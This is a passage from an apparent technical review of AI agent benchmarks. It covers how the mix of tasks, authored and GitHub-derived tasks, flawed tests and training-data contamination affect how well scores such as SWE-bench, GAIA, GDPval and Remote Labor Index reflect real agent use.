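Lv and colleagues computed the intent score only for benchmark instructions, not for the raw OpenClaw messages. If those messages averaged 3, for example, SWE-bench's 3.85 would be much closer to deployed use than RealClawBench's 6.37. Without that average, the score measures only how explicit a benchmark's instructions are, and a higher score isn't necessarily better.

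### Correcting a score for the mix of tasks

If a benchmark has the wrong mix of tasks, it may still be possible to correct the score. The usual method is to calculate a pass rate for each category and weight it by that category's share of deployed use:

S = Σ p(c) × r(c)

where r(c) is the agent's pass rate in category c. Lv and colleagues define such a score for RealClawBench, though their leaderboard reports unweighted averages. Suppose an agent gets the following results in the invented example:

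| Category | Share of deployed use | Share of benchmark | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Explanations | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Email | 20% | 0% | Unknown |

The benchmark score is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. Weighted by their deployed shares, the two tested categories contribute 0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 55 percentage points. Email could add 0 to 20 points, so the deployed pass rate lies between 55% and 75%, which is below the benchmark score.

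Ignoring email and rescaling the other two weights to add up to 100% gives 69%, but this assumes that the agent does as well on email as on the other two categories combined, which the benchmark doesn't test. The width of the range equals the untested categories' share of deployed use. WebArena and OSWorld cover none of the OpenClaw sessions under Lv and colleagues' categories, so reweighting scores from those benchmarks would leave a range from 0% to 100%.

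TV limits how much the mix of tasks can distort a score. If the pass rate within each category is the same in deployed use as on the benchmark, the overall rates can differ by at most TV, or 40 percentage points in the example. The distortion reaches this limit only if the agent passes everything in the categories the benchmark overrepresents and nothing in those it underrepresents, or the reverse. It is usually smaller, and it is zero if the agent's pass rate is the same in every category.

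RealClawBench's results show that reweighting task types can affect some models' overall scores more than others. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7's pass rates on the five task types ranged from 58.7% to 70.1%, so no reweighting of those types could move its overall score outside that range. Gemma 4 31B's pass rates ranged from 25.1% to 56.1%, so reweighting could change its score much more.

Reweighting also requires enough tasks in each category. Several of RealClawBench's 31 subtasks contain only two or three cases. With three cases, one more success raises the category's pass rate by 33 percentage points, and a large weight on that category would add much of that noise to the total score.

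A harder problem is that tasks in the same category can differ in difficulty. Reweighting assumes, for example, that the benchmark's bug fixes are about as hard as the ones users bring. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real scientific agent requests, points to one reason they may not be. A session can become a RealClawBench task only if someone can write a verifier for it. If requests that are hard to verify are also harder for agents, the pass rate will be too high in every category, and no set of weights can correct it. *K-Bench* avoids this selection by keeping requests without verifiers and having judges score the results, so its scores depend on the quality of the judges.

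Conversely, a benchmark can be far from deployed use without its scores being far off. Slinko and colleagues split each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three successive messages, which brought session length closer to their target. They tested four models on both versions. Splitting the tasks roughly doubled the cost of running the agents, but the share of tasks solved did not change consistently. The effects differed between models and were mostly about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Changing a task's form may therefore affect one measure of performance, such as cost, while barely affecting another.

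A score weighted by frequency gives almost no weight to rare but serious cases, such as destructive commands and security reviews. Slinko and colleagues recommend testing these separately and reporting the results apart from the main score.

### Human work as a yardstick

Session logs cover only what people already ask of agents. If agents are bad at legal work, or no product offers it, the logs will contain little of it. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, March 2026) therefore compares 43 benchmarks, with a total of 72,342 tasks, to the US labor market.

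Wang and colleagues took their categories from O*NET, a US government database of occupations and the work people do in them. One set covers work domains, with 23 job families at the top level, such as legal or management occupations. The other covers skills, their term for O*NET's work activities, such as getting information or coordinating with others. There are 41 of these at the most detailed level. The researchers added US employment and salary figures for each occupation. For skills, they weighted employment by O*NET's rating of how important each activity is in each job.

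A language model, GPT-5, then read each task and selected every domain and skill the task involved. To save money, Wang and colleagues mapped only a sample of 10,288 tasks. For large benchmarks, they sampled tasks in batches of five until new batches added little coverage. The model found a valid domain for 91.2% of tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%.

The paper gives two different accounts of its human validation. According to the main text, two annotators checked 90 tasks and agreed with the model on 90.9% of domain mappings and 89.3% of skill mappings. According to the appendix, three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. Some disagreements arose because the tasks were vague. For example, a request to build a music recommendation system could belong to media or to computing.

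Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills, which is consistent with 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities. This is a lenient measure, because a single task is enough to count a category as covered. Skills are also easier to cover than domains because many occupations share them. A programming task can involve getting information and analyzing data, as legal work does, but it doesn't cover the legal domain.

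Tasks are spread much less evenly than the coverage figures suggest. Wang and colleagues found that benchmark tasks were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. The table shows three fields that receive little attention even though a model classified most of their work as digital.

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
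|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment after weighting by importance. They rarely involve interacting with other people, which is common in most jobs. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, because researchers prefer work that is easy to specify in writing and to verify.

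The concentration partly depends on how the researchers sampled tasks. They took up to about 300 from most of the larger benchmarks, regardless of how widely each is used. ColBench, which tests collaborative programming and design, supplied 860 tasks, more than 8% of the sample. SWE-bench supplied 300, although it has influenced the field far more. The result therefore describes the available benchmark tasks rather than the ones developers follow most closely.

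Programming makes up a much larger share of agent use than of employment, so a benchmark collection dominated by programming represents deployed use better than it represents the labor market. Whether this emphasis on programming is a defect depends on the collection's purpose. A company choosing a coding agent doesn't need legal tasks, but a government estimating how agents affect employment does.

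The two measures can rank benchmarks in opposite orders. SWE-bench overlaps somewhat with the OpenClaw sessions and WebArena doesn't overlap at all, but WebArena covers 39.1% of work domains and SWE-bench only 13.0%. GDPval covers the most skills, at 58.5%, and ties with GAIA for domains, at 47.8%.

Coverage figures also vary between studies that use the same database. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 public benchmarks to O*NET's 41 work activities and found that they covered only 24. The other 17 were physical and managerial. Wang and colleagues reached a higher figure with fewer than a tenth as many benchmarks, probably in part because they mapped individual tasks and included two benchmarks of physical work. The larger collection also contains many variants of the same test. The 21 benchmarks it lists under "assisting and caring for others" include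 several versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Answering medical questions is relevant to caring for a patient but is a very different activity.

*Working with AI* (2025) suggests a way to connect the two measures. It sorts real conversations with AI into O*NET work activities and distinguishes what the user is trying to accomplish from what the AI does to help. Applying the same categories to agent sessions, benchmark tasks and jobs would separate work that people already give to agents but benchmarks omit from work that is common in the economy but largely absent from both agent sessions and benchmarks.

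Even a good match between categories doesn't guarantee that the benchmark tests the work in question. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, object that mapping tasks to occupations treats each task as a single unit. They propose recording four things separately: the activity a task represents, the conditions under which the agent works, the product the work requires and the part of that product the verifier checks. One task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, requires the agent to write a script that uploads a file of user records to a storage service. Six tests check, among other things, that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals. Hua and colleagues examined all 25 public tasks of this type and found that in 13, an agent could alter the source data and still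 pass every test.

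## What do authored tasks miss?

Authored tasks tend to leave out vague requests, untidy files and whatever happens after the agent first delivers its work. Writers can include much of this, but they need records of what users do to know how often each kind of request occurs.

### How people write a task

GAIA is the simplest example of the process. Mialon and colleagues wrote some questions themselves and gave them as examples to paid annotators from the company Surge AI. Each annotator chose one or more reliable sources, such as a Wikipedia page, and usually combined facts from them into a new question. The answer had to be a number or a few words, had to stay the same over time, and couldn't already be on the web in plain text. Annotators also recorded the steps and tools they used, and the researchers used these records to sort the questions into three levels of difficulty. Each question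 took about two hours to write, test with two other people, and repair if necessary.

People answered 92% of GAIA's questions correctly in 2023, and GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15% correctly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents across several benchmarks, reports a best score of 64.8% on 165 public GAIA questions, achieved by Claude Opus 4.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on command-line work, such as compiling code, training models and configuring systems. People wrote its 89 tasks by hand and checked them, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Each task has an instruction, a container (an isolated environment with the necessary files and software), a set of tests and a reference solution. The tests inspect the container after the agent finishes, so any method that produces the right result can pass. *Toward Generalist Autonomous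 Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 sampled tasks in June 2026.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on professional assignments that have no single correct answer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. There are 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. Each task went through about five rounds of human review, with revisions in between.

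To grade GDPval, other experts in the same occupation compare the agent's deliverable with a professional's, without labels showing which is which. One comparison takes over an hour, so the main results cover a subset of 220 tasks. The graders agree with each other only 71% of the time. In October 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

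### Why the tasks come out tidy

The writer of a task knows the solution, and therefore which facts a solver will need. Testing tends to add more detail, because the natural way to resolve two conflicting answers is to add a fact that rules one of them out. One GAIA question shows a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard. It specifies the standard as given on Wikipedia in 2020, and an answer with a plus or minus sign and one decimal place. Someone who was just curious would leave most of that out. Mialon and colleagues concede that such details make some questions seem unnatural, and that a real user would ask an underspecified question.

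The starting materials tend to be tidy too. A task writer has to find or create every file, and so has little reason to include ones the task doesn't need. At least half of GDPval's 220 graded tasks come with no more than one reference file. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a rival benchmark of professional work, describes a GDPval task for reporters in which the agent edits a story from a packet of sources that someone has already found and put together.

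Authored tasks also usually end when the agent first delivers a result. Xu and colleagues distinguish work that is finished at that point from work that stays open while other people review it or new events require changes. GAIA and GDPval test only the first kind. In the SWE-chat logs, users corrected the agent or reported a problem in almost half of turns, so much of deployed use happens after the point where these tests stop.

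Authored tasks reflect what their writers and organizers thought was worth testing or practical to test. GAIA's annotators, who all worked in the United States, were told to write "interesting" questions, ones where an assistant's help would be valuable. Every question is in English. GDPval excludes work that depends on proprietary software, personal data, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. In Lv and colleagues' comparison, Terminal-Bench had almost no overlap with the OpenClaw sessions (a JSD of 0.905). *TerminalWorld* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, argues that high scores on such tests may not reflect competence at routine terminal work.

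There is some evidence against this account. Experts rated 89% of the graded GDPval prompts as well specified, meaning that their clarity and detail matched what the experts would expect at work. They rated 8% as underspecified and 3% as overspecified. Professionals may brief each other this carefully, but people don't necessarily write to agents the way they write to colleagues. First messages in the JetBrains sessions averaged about 31 words. Patwardhan and colleagues list complete prompts as a limitation, because in real life it takes effort to find out what a task involves.

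### What happens when tasks are less tidy

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the complete prompts matter by cutting those in an earlier version of the graded set to an average of 42% of their original length. The cuts removed details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse with the short prompts and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

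The experiment covers only one model, GPT-5. It shows that the missing details were useful to GPT-5, but it can't show whether a person would have done better than GPT-5 without them, because no professionals worked from the same short prompts.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested people as well as AI on two versions of a task in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The original task was to find a fact in a collection of documents. For a messier version, the researchers replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and no longer said which report contained the answer. People took 53 minutes on the messier version, up from 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%.

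This happened because the original prompt mentioned an "AR report", while the name in the file was "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. When the prompt left out the name, the model searched more broadly. This is only one task, with about a hundred runs across its versions, but it shows that making a task harder for people can make it easier for an agent.

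Kwa and colleagues also scored 104 software and machine-learning tasks for messiness, giving each task one point for each of 16 features they expected to find in difficult real work. These features included mistakes that can't be undone, an environment that changes on its own, unstated requirements and no way to check an answer. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

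Messier tasks also tend to take longer, so the researchers first predicted each task's success rate from how long it takes a person. In one large group of tasks, each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points below the prediction. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

This is a correlation, and the 8.1 points may not hold for newer models. Kwa and colleagues chose features that they thought would trouble the agents of the time, and they say this choice probably exaggerates the effect. The figure also can't be extended to much messier tasks. It would put the success rate on a task with 12 messy features 71 points below the rate on an average task, which is impossible if agents complete the average task 60% of the time.

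Agents improved by similar amounts on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates for both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. An authored benchmark may therefore overstate how well agents handle messy work at any one time but still measure their rate of improvement fairly well.

The same researchers tested agents on a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, without selecting for issues that a program could grade. One issue required simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer five minutes and an outside contractor 93, and agents using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed all of about 30 attempts. In general, the agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict but about as well as the contractors' times would. On this small sample, METR's authored tasks were a reasonable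 guide to how agents compare with a skilled newcomer, but not with someone who already knows the project.

### Completed projects instead of invented ones

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing whether the trouble with authored tasks is simply that someone made them up, because it uses work that people had already been paid to do. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers for an average of $41 each, collecting 550 projects from 358 people. After filtering these and adding some work they found online, they had 240 projects. Each includes a written brief, the input files and the work that the professional delivered. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version and whether it is at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

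In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, while Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals in nearly half of GDPval comparisons. The two benchmarks differ in more than whether the work is real or invented, so that difference alone may not explain the gap.

| | GDPval, graded subset | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Experts wrote them, drawing on their own work | Mostly projects that freelancers had already completed |
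| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Type of work | 44 mainly digital occupations | 23 freelance categories, including 3D design, architecture and video |
| Grading | Experts compare unlabeled deliverables | Evaluators judge whether a client would accept the work |
| Best result, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Task length probably explains some of the difference, because models also did worse on GDPval's longer tasks. The Remote Labor Index also includes much more design and multimedia work than GDPval. To isolate the effect of inventing tasks, researchers would need to compare authored tasks with completed projects of the same type and length, and neither benchmark provides that comparison.

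Completed projects are also tidier than one might expect. The professional who did the work supplied the brief and input files, and the researchers asked for clarifications or missing materials. The researchers rejected projects that required interaction with people, as well as work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. After filtering, only 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork remained. Agents can't question a client or go through a second round of revisions.

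Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks for the research organization Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. They expect agents that improve on these benchmarks to become more useful in practice, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that agents could automate whole digital jobs. Much of this tidiness seems to come from turning work into a repeatable test, whether the work is real or invented.

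Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly, even though its tasks are realistic. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best automation rate reached 16.1% in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Claude Fable 5 achieved that rate, followed by Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the new models also ran in stronger harnesses, so the models may not account for the whole increase.

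### What authoring does well

A newly written task can't be in the training data of a model that already exists. GAIA's annotators had to check that their answers weren't online in plain text, whereas a task made from a public bug report may have had its solution online for years. The advantage fades once the tasks are published. Mialon and colleagues kept the answers to 300 GAIA questions private, but still expected the benchmark to decay. The Remote Labor Index similarly keeps all but 10 of its 240 projects private.

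Writers can also choose how hard the tasks are. METR wanted to compare models from GPT-2 onward, but its existing tasks took people at least a minute and were too hard for the oldest models. So its staff wrote 66 tasks that take people one to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, before seeing how any model performed on them. Session logs would be a poor source of such tasks, because people rarely give an agent a job that takes three seconds. Writers can also change one part of a task and measure the effect, as in the GDPval experiment. But choosing the difficulty can introduce bias, because many benchmark creators deliberately select tasks that current models fail, as Kwa and colleagues point out.

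The strongest reason to write tasks is to test rare or dangerous situations before they occur. In the logs Tang and colleagues studied, hard-to-reverse damage was so rare that collecting 100 examples would take about 187,000 coding sessions, and the damage would already have happened. A writer can create 100 such situations in containers where mistakes harm nobody. Many AI developers have committed to basing safeguards on measured capabilities, and they can't wait for examples of a capability such as helping to develop weapons to appear in the logs.

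Harmful mistakes can show up in ordinary authored tasks too. When experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing GDPval deliverables, they rated about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. But task writers could design more tasks that test for harmful mistakes than they do. Very few of METR's tasks punish a single mistake, partly because that would have made it more expensive to collect human results for comparison.

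### What better writing can repair

Of the things authored tasks miss, cluttered files are the easiest to add. Li and colleagues built JobBench's 130 tasks around folders of varied and sometimes contradictory documents. The reporter task requires comparing water-quality data from different years with government guidance and identifying the communities at risk before preparing a story. Tasks have 3.9 reference files on average, and in the harder half of the benchmark about half of the files are real public records. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had the best score in May 2026, at 45.9%.

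Li and colleagues kept a task only if their trial agents, taken together, could satisfy more than 90% of its grading criteria. This is a sensible way to remove broken tasks, but it also means that nearly every contradiction in a task's files has a resolution that the writer knows and an agent has found. At work, some contradictions between files can't be resolved, and the right response is to say so.

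Although vague requests are easy to write, they are hard to grade. A good response might be a question, a stated assumption or any of several reasonable results, and a program that checks for one answer would reject most of them. Mialon and colleagues left such requests out of GAIA for this reason. Human graders can grade them, as in the GDPval experiment, but each comparison takes over an hour.

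A writer who shortens a complete prompt decides what to remove. Real users may leave out different details, because they don't realize a detail matters or assume the agent already knows it. Writers would need to study real requests to imitate these omissions well.

Writers can also add follow-up messages, as Slinko and colleagues did when they split SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three, but a message written in advance can't respond to what the agent has just done.

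Authored tasks don't show how often users make each request, however carefully the tasks are written. GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, regardless of how many people work in that occupation or use agents there. Reviewers rated its tasks 4.4 out of 5 on average for how well they represent the occupation, but a task can be typical of a job even if people rarely give it to an agent. JobBench comes somewhat closer to users by starting from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated which of their duties they would like an AI to take over. In practice, workers may delegate quite different duties from the ones they say they want to.

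Task writers could match the mix of tasks in deployed use if they had counts of each kind, but they would have to keep revising their tasks as that mix changed.

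## What do tasks derived from public artifacts miss?

A benchmark built from public artifacts contains only work that people finished, published and left in a form that a program can check. For coding, this excludes private projects, questions about code and most changes that developers make without filing an issue first. The remaining material also has problems, because developers wrote the issues for one another and the tests for one particular fix, and both have often been on the web long enough to end up in training data.

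### How a GitHub issue becomes a task

Most benchmarks of this kind follow SWE-bench. Its raw material is the pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project's code that the maintainers can discuss, merge or reject. Jimenez and colleagues turned pull requests into tasks as follows:

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects. This leaves out private code and small or poorly maintained projects. It also leaves out questions about code, because an answer changes no files and so produces no pull request.
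2. They kept the pull requests that maintainers had merged and that resolved a GitHub issue. Rejected and abandoned changes drop out here, as does any work that never became an issue.
3. They also required changes to the project's test files. That removes most documentation and exploratory work, along with bug fixes for which nobody wrote a test.
4. They rebuilt each project as it stood before the change and discarded tasks with installation or runtime errors. Software that is hard to install is less likely to get through.
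5. They ran the pull request's tests before and after applying the rest of its changes, and kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. Refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does, often has no such fail-to-pass test.

This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests. The agent never sees the tests. It succeeds if the fail-to-pass tests pass and the tests that passed before, about 50 in a typical task, still pass.

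*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) applied a similar procedure to GitHub as a whole, in 20 programming languages, and counted the candidate tasks lost in the process.

| Pull requests remaining | Number | Share of previous row |
|---|---|---|
| All collected | 29,511,758 | – |
| With tests | 8,593,722 | 29% |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 9% |
| From a repository with enough activity | 583,809 | 72% |
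| Project installs and has a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7% |
| Issue is clear enough | 32,079 | 78% |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. Many of the others were presumably trivial, so this ratio overstates the share of worthwhile work that the benchmark misses. But even among pull requests with tests, more than nine in ten had no linked issue. Badertdinov and colleagues recovered over 120,000 of these by having a model write the missing instruction from the pull request's description and code. These instructions describe changes that already exist, so they may differ from what someone would have asked for beforehand.

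Installation is the other large obstacle. Badertdinov and colleagues' setup agent succeeded with only about 20% of repositories on a single attempt. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,000 coding tasks, started from about 50,000 pull requests and could automatically build a working environment for around 2% of them. Repairs by 30 experts raised this to 8%. SWE-rebench V2 requires each project to fit in a single container, which limits its coverage of software that needs several services or an external database. Developers who use an agent at work usually have such software running already.

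SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of programming work. According to Raykar (2025), over 40% of its tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites. The rest come from other libraries, and none come from web applications. In a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain describe the set as focused on simple bug fixes in familiar open-source repositories. In the full SWE-bench, the developers' own fix changes an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files.

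### Developers write issues for each other

A SWE-bench issue averages 195 words, about six times the length of the average first message in the JetBrains sessions. Someone who reports a bug to strangers has to explain how to reproduce it, what happened and what should have happened. A developer working with an agent in their own project can point to a file or paste an error message, and correct the agent if it misunderstands.

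*RealSWE* (2026) compares prompts from SWE-chat with the problem statements in SWE-bench-style benchmarks, using six categories of information and four dimensions of writing style. The real prompts were far shorter and less structured. When the researchers varied the information and style of benchmark tasks accordingly, the agents' measured performance changed substantially. Saying what the software should do and why the user wanted it helped the agents most, so a short request can still be good if it includes both.

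In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when information is missing. They had GPT-4o shorten all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, then ran each of six models with the full issue, with the short version, and with the short version plus a chance to question another model that had the full text.

Every model did worst with the short issue alone and best with the full one. Asking questions improved performance by up to 74% over the short issue. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue performance, but Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own. Unless the prompt required questions, the models went ahead without asking on most tasks. The ordinary SWE-bench format can't reveal this habit because the agent has nobody to ask.

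The short issues were probably vaguer than most real requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that real SWE-bench issues marked as underspecified by human reviewers contained more code, error messages and other technical details than the short ones. However, some models may have memorized details that GPT-4o had removed. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled the gaps with information about the project learned in training. The experiment shows that these models from 2024 and 2025 depended on the details in GitHub issues, but it gives only a rough idea of how much worse they would perform on real users' requests. Newer models may be affected less.

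Developers can assign GitHub issues directly to some agents, such as GitHub's Copilot, and the SWE-bench format is realistic for that use. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) uses 32 quality criteria to compare issues that led to merged pull requests with issues whose pull requests developers closed without merging. The comparison is meant to help developers improve their issues, which suggests that an issue good enough for a human reader may not be good enough for Copilot. Issues written for agents may also come to differ from those in SWE-bench, which all date from 2023 or earlier.

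Benchmark designers can write shorter instructions. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, keeps the task descriptions in its own benchmark short and uses agents to grade the results. But short instructions are hard to combine with SWE-bench's test-based grading, because even long GitHub issues often omit details that the tests require.

### Tests written for one fix

SWE-bench grades an agent's solution with the tests that developers added in the original pull request. Developers write those tests to confirm that their own change works, and they have no reason to make sure the tests would also accept someone else's solution.

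In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks had already passed a human review in 2024. At least six software engineers examined each of the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found that at least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions that could cause correct solutions to fail. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked for features missing from the description in another 18.8%. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

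One of the flawed tasks comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user had filed an issue asking for its diagram generator to show the declared types of variables. The developer who added this feature wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, but the issue doesn't mention it. An agent that produces the right diagrams with a differently named function fails because the tests can't find `get_annotation`.

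A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has a different flaw. Its pull request fixed three separate problems with one function, but the benchmark gives agents only one of the three issues as the instruction. Agents often fixed the problem they were told about but failed on the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, where flawed tasks are naturally more common. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified. To estimate the problem across the whole set, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) had two models read each task's issue and tests and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. It flagged a task only if both models judged that some would not.

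The models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. On a separate group of tasks with known answers, they had caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. If those rates held for all of SWE-bench Verified, the true share s would satisfy

0.89 × s + 0.04 × (1 − s) = 0.234

which gives s ≈ 0.23, so the two kinds of error almost cancel out. But the known answers came from tasks on which all the human reviewers agreed, or that others had already repaired, so the models may be less accurate on borderline cases.

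The 30 best submissions on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks may just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the test requirements that the issues didn't justify. They then regraded 2,186 patches (sets of code changes) that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. Counting these as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each submission's total, or 7 to 12 percentage points.

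Some of the 61% may be wrong patches that passed only because the test was looser. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on unflagged tasks as well, 29% of the previously failed patches on those tasks passed. This gap suggests that unfair tests explain much of the gain, but probably not all.

Tests can also be too weak. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens the tests in SWE-bench Verified by covering code that the original tests never reached and by generating plausible wrong patches that a good test should reject. The new tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions, according to Aggarwal and Hu's summary. The score of one November 2025 submission, which used Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 74.4% to 58.0%.

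The corrections for strict and weak tests are similar in size, but they don't cancel out because they affect different tasks and agents. All 30 submissions changed rank under the stronger tests. Strengthening a test can also add an arbitrary requirement. Small score differences between agents on these benchmarks may therefore be due as much to the tests as to the agents.

### Published fixes in training data

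The fix for every SWE-bench task was public before the benchmark existed. AI companies train their models on open-source code, so a model may have seen the old code, the issue, the developers' fix and the tests.

In the same audit, OpenAI looked for signs of this in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It had GPT-5 question each model about every task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the correct fix and could change its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much specific knowledge each answer revealed. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

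All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the developers' exact fix for one Django task from a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix in the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the problem and the fix, including line numbers, when given only a task's ID.

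OpenAI published examples but not the number of affected tasks, so the audit doesn't show how many points each model gained. A model that can recite a fix when pressed may not use that memory while working, but in at least one case the memory seems to have mattered. The tests for a Django task require an `edit_only` parameter, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django and expected hidden tests to check for it. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

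Contamination is especially damaging when tests are too strict. If the tests require an arbitrary name from the original fix, an agent that remembers the fix already knows the name, while one that has never seen it has to guess. The two agents could get different scores even if they are equally good at programming.

The same question applies to later scores. *SLR-Eval* (2026) cites best results on SWE-bench Verified of 79.2% in December 2025 and 97% by September 2026. At 97%, the agent failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found flawed.

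The model may have remembered the fixes, or become good at guessing what each project's developers would do. The reviewers may also have overestimated how many correct solutions the tests reject. Aggarwal and Hu offer some support for the guessing explanation. Their models wrongly flagged four tasks that people considered sound, and nearly all the top submissions passed those tasks by making the choice the tests expected. Following a project's conventions is a useful skill, but the score alone isn't enough to tell it apart from memory.

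### Newer issues

One remedy for contaminated tasks is to collect new ones. Jimenez and colleagues designed their method so that anyone could add issues created after a model's training date. They also found that most models did about equally well on pull requests from before and after 2023. But the best model, Claude 2, solved fewer than 5% of the tasks in either group, even when it was given the right files, so we can't infer much about today's models from this comparison.

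*SWE-rebench* (2025) automates the collection of new tasks and has a private leaderboard, so results don't depend on each developer's own harness and reporting. SWE-bench-Live also adds recent issues. When Xu and colleagues compared it with SWE-Compass, it had 1,319 Python tasks from 93 repositories, while SWE-bench Verified had tasks from 12.

Like newly written tasks, new issues protect against contamination only until developers train the next model, so the benchmark needs a steady supply of them. Scores from different months are then harder to compare, because the new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones. Although the fix for a new issue is also new, the model's training data may still cover the project much better than it would cover a company's private code.

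Using newer issues doesn't fix overly strict tests, because the issues are selected in the same way. In a sample of 300 tasks from SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues found that some had tests that relied on names or other details missing from the issue. They therefore supply the names of the functions and classes used in the tests, with a short description of each. This makes the task fairer to the agent but less like an ordinary request.

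### SWE-bench Pro and its graders

SWE-bench Pro involves a similar trade-off. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained repositories, including business applications and developer tools. Many of the tasks would take a professional hours or days. Scale AI, which made the benchmark, published 731 of the 1,865 tasks and kept the rest private, including a set from commercial code. People checked every task and added context, such as explicit requirements and the names used in the tests.

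SWE-bench Pro seems less contaminated than SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI applied its questioning method to SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these twice, once with AI agents and a researcher who made the final decision, and once with five software engineers per task. The engineers were stricter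 and found more tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

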